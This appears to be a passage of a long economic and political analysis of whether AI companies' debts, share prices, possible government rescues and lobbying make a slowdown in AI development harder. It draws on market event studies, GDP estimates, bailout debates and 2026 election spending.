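The table applies the same beta to all three dates. It is only illustrative, particularly for Anthropic, because six earlier days of trading are far too few to estimate a beta. But even with a beta of 3, the market's movement would account for less than 2 points of Anthropic's rise.

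| Date and company | Actual return | S&P 500 | Predicted return | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September, Nvidia | −3.4% | −0.5% | −0.9% | −2.5 points |
| 5 November, Nvidia | −9.3% | −4.4% | −7.5% | −1.8 points |
| 30 November, Anthropic | +15.9% | +0.6% | +1.0% | +14.9 points |

This method is suspect because it rates Nvidia's performance as worse in September than in November, even though the November fall was almost three times as large.

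The method understates the effect of AI news because AI companies make up much of the index. Suppose again that they are 30% of it. Bad news that lowers their value by 10% and doesn't affect other companies then lowers the index by 3%. For an AI company with a beta of 1.7, the method attributes 5.1 points of the 10% fall (1.7 × 3%) to the market and only the remaining 4.9 points to the news. But the news caused the entire fall, so the method misses about half of its effect.

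If AI companies make up a share w of the index, the method finds only 1 − βw of the true effect, which is less than a third when w is 40%. In September, gains elsewhere kept the index fairly steady, so the method subtracted little. In November, the index fell with the AI companies, and the method treated most of Nvidia's fall as ordinary market movement.

A researcher could reduce the problem by comparing Nvidia with companies outside AI, but this could still understate the effect. AI construction drives much of America's economic growth, so news that threatens it can also lower the shares of banks, builders and retailers. Subtracting their losses from Nvidia's would again remove part of the effect.

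### Do investors fear limits on construction more than a delay?

These events are consistent with investors worrying much more about limits on building data centres than about one developer pausing for a few weeks. The chip index fell about twice as far on 5 November as it had after Amodei's essay, while the wider market rose on the day that Anthropic announced its delay. This difference would make economic sense, because Anthropic still has to pay for its computing during a six-week delay, so its suppliers lose little, whereas chipmakers lose sales if a data centre never opens.

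September fits this pattern less well, because chip shares fell sharply even though Amodei had called for slower development of models. Erik Kratz, an investment manager in Chicago, told Reuters that chipmakers and other suppliers were the companies most exposed to slower improvement in AI. Investors may fear anything that could reduce spending on chips, whether it comes from voters or developers.

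The size of a price fall also depends on how surprising the news is. If news raises the probability of a slowdown by Δp, and the slowdown would reduce a company's value by a fraction L, its price should fall by roughly Δp × L. A 6% fall could mean that investors see an extra 10% chance of losing 60% of the company's value, or an extra 60% chance of losing 10%, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

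This makes the September and November events hard to compare. Amodei had been asking for a slower pace for eleven weeks when Anthropic delayed its model, so investors may already have expected something like it. The election changed expectations about much more than data centres.

Three dates are also too few to establish a pattern, especially since people remember these dates partly because prices moved. A better test would cover every announcement that made a slowdown more or less likely, including those investors ignored. It would use prices from the minutes around each announcement, which would help separate the effect of Amodei's essays from that of bond yields or index purchases. It would also check whether the companies most dependent on new construction consistently fell furthest.

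### Did falling prices change anyone's decision?

Investors' losses can make a slowdown harder only if someone who can slow AI down responds to them. There has been little sign of that so far this autumn.

The changes to the companies' share sales came too early to be a response to the markets. Altman announced OpenAI's postponement before markets opened on 14 September. Anthropic moved its sale from October to November, but a source told The Wall Street Journal that the company had chosen the new date before the public debate about slowing down, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. After the sell-off on 5 November, some analysts wondered whether Anthropic would wait longer, but it went ahead two weeks later.

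Anthropic then announced its delay while Nvidia's shares were still more than a third below their October record, and less than a week after its own shares had briefly traded below the $83 that investors paid in the share sale. This suggests that market losses had not made Anthropic unwilling to slow down. But its founders control most of the votes, and a company with less protection from its shareholders might have acted differently. Carlson expects that once AI developers are publicly owned, "shareholders are going to be demanding of them to continue to grow".

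President Trump called the dangers of AI "a hoax" on 14 September, as shares were falling. He had opposed slowing AI well before then, so his remark isn't evidence that the market changed his mind. The new Democratic majorities don't take office until January, and it is too early to know whether November's market losses will make them more cautious about restricting data centres.

The Federal Reserve might respond sooner. Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics said in November that further falls in technology shares and oil prices could make another interest-rate rise in early 2027 unnecessary. That would make borrowing cheaper for the companies building data centres, even if no politician changed position on AI.

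## Would governments protect AI companies as too big to fail?

A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. The phrase became common in 1984, when American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks. At a hearing on the rescue, Congressman Stewart McKinney said the country now had a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail". The regulators protected all of the bank's bondholders and depositors, including depositors with balances far above the insurance limit. The shareholders lost almost everything, and the top managers lost their jobs.

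In 2009 the IMF and other international bodies proposed three tests for deciding which financial firms are systemically important: the firm's size, its links to other firms (who loses money if it can't pay), and whether anyone else could quickly take over its work.

Banks are unusual because they can collapse in a day, as depositors rush to withdraw their money and payments stop. A bankrupt AI company could keep its servers running for months while a court sorted out its debts, so a government would have less reason to rescue it immediately.

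### Applying the tests to AI companies

OpenAI is large and has business ties to many other companies. In *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper, Ramzanali (2026) notes that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are among OpenAI's largest investors and also supply it, so if it failed they would lose a customer as well as an investment.

But other companies could replace much of what OpenAI does. Its users could switch to Claude or Gemini within days. Oracle would find it harder to replace OpenAI as a customer, because no rival would have to take over the $300 billion contract. A rival that gained OpenAI's users might rent the same machines from Oracle, probably at a lower price. But if OpenAI had failed because demand for AI was falling, rivals would have little use for the machines.

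Nvidia is harder to replace. AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they probably couldn't supply all of Nvidia's customers quickly. According to Ramzanali, Nvidia has also invested in most neoclouds and in every major model developer that doesn't belong to a big technology company. But even if Nvidia went bankrupt, its chip designs would survive and a new owner could keep selling the chips. The government would need to keep the business running but not to protect its shareholders.

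A hyperscaler has most in common with a bank. Hospitals, banks and government agencies run their software on its computers, and moving to another cloud can take months or years. A government would almost certainly step in if a hyperscaler's cloud was about to shut down.

Yet hyperscalers are also the least likely to need help. Ramzanali says the big four and Oracle hold over $350 billion in cash and liquid assets, and the big four have very profitable businesses besides AI. Oracle is weaker, and its credit rating was just above junk in March. Even if Oracle failed, the government could keep its cloud running without paying for its unfinished data centres.

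The case for a rescue is clearest for the sector as a whole, because nothing could quickly replace its spending. Roche (2026) estimates in *AI & US* that hyperscalers and AI labs carry $604 billion of debt and lease liabilities, plus about $2.4 trillion of further commitments. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth.

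But a government can support the economy without saving any particular company. It could cut interest rates, extend unemployment insurance and lend to banks while OpenAI's shareholders lost everything.

### The November 2025 "backstop" episode

OpenAI had asked the government for financial help before its finance chief's remark drew attention to the subject. On 27 October 2025 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, servers and electrical grid equipment. He wrote that this would "lower the effective cost of capital", according to PYMNTS. OpenAI also asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law for supporting industries important to national defence, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

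The Edge Singapore reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a business conference on 5 November that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". With a government guarantee, lenders would charge less, and taxpayers would bear the loss if the borrower defaulted. After fierce criticism, Friar withdrew the remark and said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

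Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on Thursday that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He also wanted governments to build AI infrastructure themselves, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*.

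The same day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place", according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*. Unnamed officials told reporters that a bailout was not being considered. Sacks was relying on the substitute test, which addresses the failure of one developer but not of the whole sector at once.

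Altman defended the tax credit as "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", Business Day (2025) reports. The two do differ in who benefits and what the government risks. A 35% credit on a $10 billion investment is worth $3.5 billion to any company that qualifies, whether or not it is in financial trouble. A loan guarantee may cost the government nothing, but it could cost most of the loan if the borrower fails. But both make building cheaper and so increase the amount that a later slowdown would put at risk.

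Warren was not reassured, and on 18 November she wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have "no choice but to step in". She cited OpenAI's debts, losses and requests for help as evidence, but these would look much the same if the company only wanted cheap financing. In January 2026 she asked OpenAI directly when it would seek or accept government support.

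### What support have AI companies received?

Myers West told the Senate in June 2026 that a bailout was "arguably already underway". Her examples include:

- a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres
- $1 billion of AI funding in the 2025 tax and spending law
- federal land for data centres.

A 2025 executive order also encourages agencies to support data centres with loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives, according to Ramzanali. About forty states offer subsidies too. In Missouri, a data centre that costs $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales taxes. Politicians in Georgia, Virginia, Ohio, Illinois and elsewhere have proposed cutting back such tax breaks.

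"Bailout" seems the wrong word for most of this. The two billion-dollar items total less than 0.1% of the $3 trillion in Roche's estimate, and neither saved anyone from bankruptcy. A Labor Department proposal to open retirement accounts to private credit comes closer to a bailout, because it would bring in new buyers for loans that current owners may want to sell. It would also expose more savers to AI.

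In August 2026 the Treasury said it would buy back more of its own long-term bonds, hoping to hold down interest rates. In Dow Jones' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail*, Matt Brill of the investment firm Invesco called this a form of support, though not a bailout. But lower rates help every long-term borrower, so the policy is weak evidence of special treatment for AI.

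The government might also take shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would give the public a half stake in each of the largest ones and let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. President Trump said in June that he was discussing a "partnership" in which the public would receive pieces of the companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that officials and AI executives, including Altman, had discussed voluntary transfers of shares, perhaps to pay dividends to households.

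These plans could have opposite effects on a slowdown. If the public owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, a slowdown that cut its value by 10% would cost the public $50 billion. Sanders's bill would at least give the government the power to slow the company down. A stake without that power would give the government, and perhaps every household, a reason to want AI shares to rise. Trump seemed to welcome this effect on public opinion, saying that if Americans can benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

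### Does AI supply half of American growth?

In late November 2025 Sacks cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had supplied nearly half of American economic growth in the first half of the year. This is a share of growth rather than of the whole economy, so if GDP grows by 2% in a year and AI investment supplies half of that, it adds 1% to GDP.

The share depends heavily on how economists treat imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company imports $100 of chips, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. According to ColoradoBiz, computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and Nvidia and other American chip companies make many of their products in Asia. If a $10 billion data centre used only imported computers, building it would add about $2.5 billion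 to American GDP.

Estimates that don't subtract imports can be very high. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software was equal to 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution over the whole year at "basically zero". Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes estimates by three Federal Reserve economists that show how much imports matter. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* makes a similar calculation for the bank ING.

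| Estimate | Period | Contribution before imports | Contribution after imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve economists, from Axios | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 percentage points | 0.14 points |
| Federal Reserve economists, from Axios | First quarter of 2026 | About 1.18 points | 0.73 points, or 35% of growth |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

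Knightley settles on about a third, because some of the equipment and software has nothing to do with AI. That is a reasonable estimate for 2026, but the contribution varies a lot between quarters. At the end of 2025 it was only 0.14 percentage points, but the economy was growing so slowly that this was still more than a quarter of its growth.

None of these figures measures what the country would lose in a slowdown. Investment adds to growth only when it rises. If companies spend $700 billion on AI both this year and next, that spending adds nothing to next year's growth, even though construction crews are just as busy. A government that cares about growth might therefore worry even if spending stopped rising.

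However, a fall in AI investment would also reduce imports, which would soften the effect on GDP. In the two quarters the Federal Reserve economists examined, imports cancelled 38% of AI's gross contribution in one and 81% in the other. At those rates, a $100 billion cut in AI investment would directly reduce American GDP by between $19 billion and $62 billion, or at most about 0.2%. Business investment outside technology might also recover. It fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026, and Knightley thinks AI spending displaced some of it.

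Falling share prices could do more damage. Knightley assumes that people spend 1.5 cents more for every dollar their wealth rises, while Myers West's figures imply that they spend 3.5 cents less for every dollar their shares lose in value. At those rates, households would have cut their spending by roughly $45 billion to $105 billion if the $3 trillion that shares lost on 5 November 2026 had never come back. Knightley spreads the extra spending over several years, so the cut in any one year could be smaller.

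### Does an expected rescue make lending cheaper?

If lenders expect the government to cover their losses, they will lend to AI companies at lower interest rates, and the companies will build more than they otherwise would. This is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when they expect someone else to bear the loss.

Suppose a borrower has a probability p of defaulting in a year, and a default would cost the lender a fraction L of its money. The lender must charge at least p × L on top of the interest on a safe loan. If the lender thinks the government would cover the loss with probability q, this minimum falls to p × L × (1 − q).

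If a loan has a 5% chance of default each year and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, they need to charge 3% a year to cover the expected loss. A 50% chance of a government rescue halves that charge to 1.5%, which saves the borrower $150 million a year on a $10 billion loan. Some data centres that were too expensive at the old rate then become worth building. The added debt would make a crash more harmful, which makes a rescue more likely and could lower rates again.

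Some financiers expect government help. James Pruskowski, an asset manager, told Dow Jones that the AI revolution was "too big to fail". Analysts at Bank of America argued that the Federal Reserve's emergency pandemic programmes had permanently lowered the extra interest on highly rated corporate bonds, since the Fed could restart those programmes. Ramzanali also points to a J.P. Morgan analysis of how the industry will pay for its data centres. After counting every ordinary source of money, the bank's analysts found a $1.4 trillion gap, which they labelled "Need for Alternative Capital/Government".

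But the effect that Bank of America described applies to all highly rated companies, not just those building AI. Another reason the largest AI borrowers pay low rates is that they are rich. In November 2026, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost 12.7% a year. It would have been cheap if lenders had been confident that the government would rescue the whole industry. Assuming lenders would lose 60% of what they are owed in a default, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance each year of a default with no rescue.

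Moral hazard is therefore a better explanation for the hyperscalers' cheap borrowing than for smaller builders' debts, and it may explain little even for the hyperscalers. It could also make a slowdown easier, because lenders who expect the government to repay them have less reason to fight limits on AI. The Treasury, however, would have more reason to resist those limits, because it would have to repay the lenders.

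### Do officials avoid rules to protect growth?

A government can also protect AI companies by not regulating them. If it relies on AI investment for growth and on rising share prices for capital-gains tax, it may avoid any rule that could end the boom, even if it has no plan to rescue the companies. Ruling out a bailout gives it more reason to prevent a crash.

On a Monday in November 2025, Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." When people read this as support for a bailout, he wrote the next day that he opposed one and did not think it necessary, according to Asianet Newsable.

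Sacks later applied the same reasoning to slowing AI down. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* that, at a meeting with technology leaders and lawmakers near the end of his time in office, Sacks attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". In May 2026, after leaving that post, he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He was still on the president's science and technology council at the time, according to Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*.

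Sacks's words are good evidence that a senior official used growth as an argument against slowing AI, but weaker evidence that growth determined the policy. Sacks is a venture capitalist who favoured light regulation, and Fortune (2026) reports that he also opposed state AI laws because he feared losing the race with China. He might have opposed a slowdown even if AI had added nothing to GDP.

He also overstated AI's share of economic growth, writing in May that it had supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter. That is more than twice the Federal Reserve economists' estimate after accounting for imports. An official who believes his figure may fear a slowdown more than the economy's actual dependence on AI justifies.

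Researchers could test whether economic growth influences AI policy by comparing what officials do when AI's contribution to growth rises and falls. If officials resisted limits just as strongly when AI investment added almost nothing to growth, ideology, lobbying or fear of China would explain their behaviour better.

### Could the government support the economy and still slow AI?

Dependence on an industry doesn't always prevent regulation. After the government rescued the banks in 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial rules. Ramzanali cites research that found the law made the financial system safer, but he notes that the largest banks have grown since. The government also rescued Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, though it wasn't on the official list of systemically important institutions. And Dodd-Frank came after the crash, so it is weak evidence that a government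 would restrain an industry during a boom.

A government could also attach safety conditions to its help. A developer that wanted a loan guarantee might have to accept outside testing and stop a training run if inspectors found a serious problem. The government would have the most bargaining power if it set these terms early, because in the middle of a crash it might be too worried about the economy to deny help to a company that rejected them.

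Finally, the government could protect lenders without protecting a developer's plans. Regulators did something similar at Continental Illinois, where depositors and bondholders got their money while shareholders and managers bore the consequences of their mistakes. In a slowdown, the government could cover part of the rent on idle data centres, so that a pause in training didn't bankrupt their owners. It would have to limit these payments, or landlords and lenders would take more risk because they expected them.

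Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare for a crash. He opposes bailing out AI companies or the financial firms that lend to them, and says any relief should give the public something in return, such as shares. He would ban the industry from investing in its own customers if that practice helped cause a crash. He would also ban large debt deals that hide where the money comes from, and stop state and local subsidies immediately.

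Two of his other proposals could make a later slowdown easier, though he designed them for a different purpose. In the first, public laboratories would buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud, so the government could decide how much training to run on some of the chips. The second would separate AI models from data centres, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. A data-centre owner that didn't develop models would have less reason to care whether its customers used the chips for training or inference, as long as they paid.

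Myers West asked Congress to act sooner by investigating the support that AI companies already receive, stopping what she considers a bailout, and making the companies' financing more transparent. If Congress cut off the support, some projects would become too expensive to build, and a future government would have less investment to worry about when it considered slowing AI.

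## Do companies that depend on fast progress lobby against limits?

Some companies that depend on fast progress lobby against limits, but others lobby for them. Anthropic owes $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing, and has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with no computing bills on that scale, gave $50 million to a group that opposes such rules.

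Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of US disclosure. Companies must report what they spend on lobbying Congress. Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some non-profits can campaign on political issues without naming their donors, so part of the money is hidden.

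### Who paid, and how much?

Leading the Future, the largest network opposed to strict rules, started in August 2025. It pays for campaigns through a committee for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and, since October 2026, one for candidates who favour data centres (Building the Future). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a summary of FEC filings, puts the total raised at $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. These four people supplied 93% of the money, which fits Olson's point that members with a lot at stake may pay for a whole campaign themselves.

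Public First, the main network on the other side, has three super PACs and a parent non-profit, Public First Action. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the non-profit has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. In a July statement, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either of the company's two gifts to influence elections. However, Anthropic's money can pay for public education, which leaves other donors' money free for campaigns. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Dario Amodei also personally gave the super PACs $1 million, and other Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million.

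Meta set up its own political committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) lists $45 million for its national committee and $20 million for one in California, plus smaller committees in Texas and Illinois. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by 22 June. Google and Meta also fund a committee for California's legislative races.

OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million. Lobbying totals cover every issue a company lobbies on, so they overstate what it spent on AI rules.

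By Election Day, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and Public First said it had spent over $63 million, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

The AI networks' spending is also small compared with what a slowdown could cost. Leading the Future's $54 million is about 1% of the $5.7 billion of computing that Anthropic might waste in a six-week pause. If the industry believed campaign money could reliably prevent a slowdown, it would have reason to spend far more. Perhaps its leaders doubted the money would work, or didn't think Congress was likely to slow them down.

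The filings also show little about where the committees' money went. In a complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) accused American Mission and Think Big of paying almost all their suppliers through shell companies, which would hide who really received the money.

### Which races did they enter, and who won?

Both networks concentrated on primaries, in which each party chooses its candidate. They spent $50.7 million there, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). According to *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News), Leading the Future thought that money did more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The Intercept instead says the industry pulled back once it saw how voters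 felt about AI.

| Race | Spending by the two networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US House, New York 12th district | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15 million for him | Bores lost the Democratic primary |
| US Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost the general election |
| Governor of Florida | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican | Donalds won |
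| US House, Illinois 8th district | Leading the Future: $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won the Democratic primary |
| US House, North Carolina 4th district | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee narrowly won the Democratic primary |
| US House, Colorado 8th district | Public First: $0.6 million against Manny Rutinel's opponent | Rutinel won |
| US House, Florida 25th district | Leading the Future: $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $0.9 million for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |

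Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners even if it spent nothing.

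Competitive races are more informative, and most of Leading the Future's candidates in them lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a WIRED report. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, so her defeat doesn't show that the money backfired.

The two networks sometimes supported the same candidate, such as Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Their early advertisements often didn't mention AI (NBC News, 2026), so a win for one of their candidates is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI rules.

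### Alex Bores and New York's RAISE Act

Bores co-sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as a member of New York's state assembly. The law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. It doesn't cap training, so it would cost a large developer very little compared with a pause.

After Bores entered the race for Congress in October 2025, Leading the Future made him its main target. An early advertisement claimed that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Public First spent money to support him, and a super PAC started by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent another $3.3 million. Together they spent more than twice as much for Bores as Think Big spent against him.

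Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law, the RAISE Act, but didn't attract the same attacks. Leading the Future could claim to have helped beat Bores, but the district still chose a supporter of the act. It is also hard to say that the attacks caused his loss, since NPR's reporters thought the advertising had mainly made him better known in a crowded field.

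Molly White, an independent researcher who criticises the technology industry, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI rules, but that the race could frighten other candidates. Winning the seat may therefore not have been the goal. If the race did frighten other candidates, the damage would be bills that legislators never introduced, which campaign filings can't reveal.

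The campaign against Bores also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. Public First's organisers said that a backlash against industry spending had helped their own fundraising, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), though they have an obvious reason to describe their donors that way. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

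### The attempt to override state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. By October, its supporters were planning another attempt, according to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025).

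In March 2026, the White House published a framework that called on Congress to override state AI laws. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt the framework.

A federal override of state AI laws could make the rules weaker or stricter, depending on what Congress replaced them with. Developers would have fewer duties if Congress cancelled the RAISE Act and required nothing new, but more if it required every developer to pass outside safety tests before releasing a model. Leading the Future and Anthropic both say they want national standards, but Anthropic opposes freezing state laws before Congress has adopted adequate federal safeguards.

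Congress had done neither by the November elections. NPR reported in the summer that legislators were still arguing over whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation. NDTV quotes the investor Ritesh Malik, who expects another fight over state laws in the new Congress but no sweeping federal rules before 2029, because the White House still opposes them.

### Did companies argue that limits would waste their investment?

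Companies and their donors rarely made this argument in public. They talked about innovation, China and conflicting state rules instead.

| Who made the argument | Where | What they said | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | RAISE Act and Bores | State laws would conflict and "crush innovation" | Conflicting rules, innovation |
| Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor | RAISE Act and Bores | Bores would slow America down and make it lose to China | China |
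| Leading the Future | Federal override | One national framework would create jobs and growth | Conflicting rules, growth |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive | Federal override | Separate state rules would halt the industry and harm national security | Conflicting rules, security |
| American Mission | Advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas candidate | Gober would promote American technology investment and help beat China | New investment, China |

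Only the Gober advertisement mentions investment (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*), and even that was about attracting new money, not protecting what companies had already spent. As a White House adviser, David Sacks warned much more openly that a fall in AI investment could cause a recession.

Public arguments are weak evidence of private motives, though. A campaign meant mainly to protect Marc Andreessen's returns wouldn't tell voters so. Leading the Future chose messages it hoped would win votes, and at least one was a poor choice. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said after the election that "beat China" hadn't worked in places where it needed to.

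### Does financial exposure predict a company's position?

If financial exposure determined how companies lobby, those with the most to lose from a slowdown would oppose AI rules most strongly. The table compares what each company has at stake with what it has done about AI rules.

| Company | Type | Exposure | Position on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases | Supports state transparency laws and a federal power to block dangerous models |
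| OpenAI | Developer | Over $1 trillion of computing deals, some only planned | Backed California AI bills in September 2026 and wants mandatory national rules, though its president funded Leading the Future |
| Meta | Developer and hyperscaler | Over $800 billion of commitments | Funds committees intended partly to counter state AI rules |
| Alphabet | Developer and cloud company | $924 billion of purchase commitments | Funds a California election committee alongside Meta |
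| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud companies | A large part of the hyperscalers' $2.4 trillion of commitments | Not among the largest named donors to either network |
| Nvidia | Chipmaker | Future chip orders and shares in its customers | Opposes separate state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital firm | Shares in AI companies, including OpenAI | Its founders are Leading the Future's largest donors |

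A company's contractual debts poorly predict whether it lobbies against limits on AI development. Meta fits the theory that companies with large debts oppose limits, but Anthropic and OpenAI owe comparable sums and have asked for more regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave the most money to stop regulation, yet the firm can lose only what it has invested.

Share ownership might predict positions better. A venture fund earns most of its money from a few companies that grow enormously, so it has a strong reason to oppose anything that could slow their growth. But Anthropic's founders also own shares whose value depends on growth, and Amodei gave $1 million to the other side.

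OpenAI and Anthropic have similar businesses and both rely on enormous computing contracts, but their leaders took opposite sides in the Bores race. OpenAI's president funded the attacks on Bores, while Anthropic's chief executive and several of its employees gave to the network that defended him. The companies' financial exposure can't explain this split. OpenAI's position also differed from its president's, since the company later backed the California bills and, as Reuters reported in September, called for mandatory national safety rules.

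Leading the Future's spending clustered in Georgia, New York and Texas, where developers are building many data centres. This gives some support to the theory that companies that depend on fast progress lobby against limits. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that he thought the spending depended mainly on a candidate's willingness to build data centres or deregulate AI. But these are also large states with many seats in Congress, so any national campaign would probably spend heavily there.

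A bigger problem with using these positions as a test is that most of the laws in dispute would barely affect how fast anyone trains a model, so a company can support them without supporting a slowdown. Publishing a safety report, for example, costs Anthropic almost nothing compared with its computing bill, so its debts give it little reason to oppose a law that requires one.

However, Anthropic has asked for something more expensive, a way for the government "to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. If the government blocked one of Anthropic's finished models, the company would still owe rent on the chips used to train it but couldn't sell the model. This is good evidence that large debts don't always make a company oppose limits, though Anthropic might object if officials used the power against it.

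A heavily indebted company may also resist slowing down alone but support a limit that applies to every company, because it would lose fewer customers to rivals if they had to slow down too.

### What else could explain these positions?

Sincere belief is a good explanation for some of the largest donations. In October 2023, before most of the current computing contracts existed, Andreessen published a manifesto claiming that slowing AI would cause deaths. He already invested in technology companies, so this view suited his financial interests, but he didn't adopt it to protect the recent spending. Amodei has also worried about AI risks for years.

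Companies may also lobby against limits because they fear lawsuits. Citation Needed describes Leading the Future as seeking a federal framework that would override stronger state rules, including those on consumer protection and liability. A company that feared paying damages to people harmed by its chatbot would oppose such state rules even if it owned all its chips outright. But fear of liability doesn't explain why Anthropic asked for civil penalties against developers that break safety rules.

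Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules because they would hurt its smaller competitors. A safety law that cost every developer $10 million a year would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue. This difference would also help explain why venture capitalists, who own shares in many start-ups, oppose such laws. The explanation is weaker if the rules cover only the most powerful models, as Anthropic proposes, because most start-ups don't train any.

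Anthropic's safety advocacy could also hurt its business. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that this advocacy could provoke political backlash. A prospectus lists almost anything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show that a backlash is likely. Still, a company that wanted rules purely for commercial advantage would have to weigh that risk against an uncertain benefit.

The China argument is the hardest to separate from financial motives. When President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he cited rivalry with China, and he has often said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." If he believes a slowdown would let China take the lead, he would oppose one even if American companies had spent nothing on data centres. But a politician who mainly wanted to protect the stock market could give the same reason.

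People who worry about China can also support very different policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips so that the United States and its allies keep their lead. These controls cost Anthropic little because it buys chips rather than selling them, while Nvidia loses customers. The companies' financial interests match their policies more closely on export controls than on safety rules.

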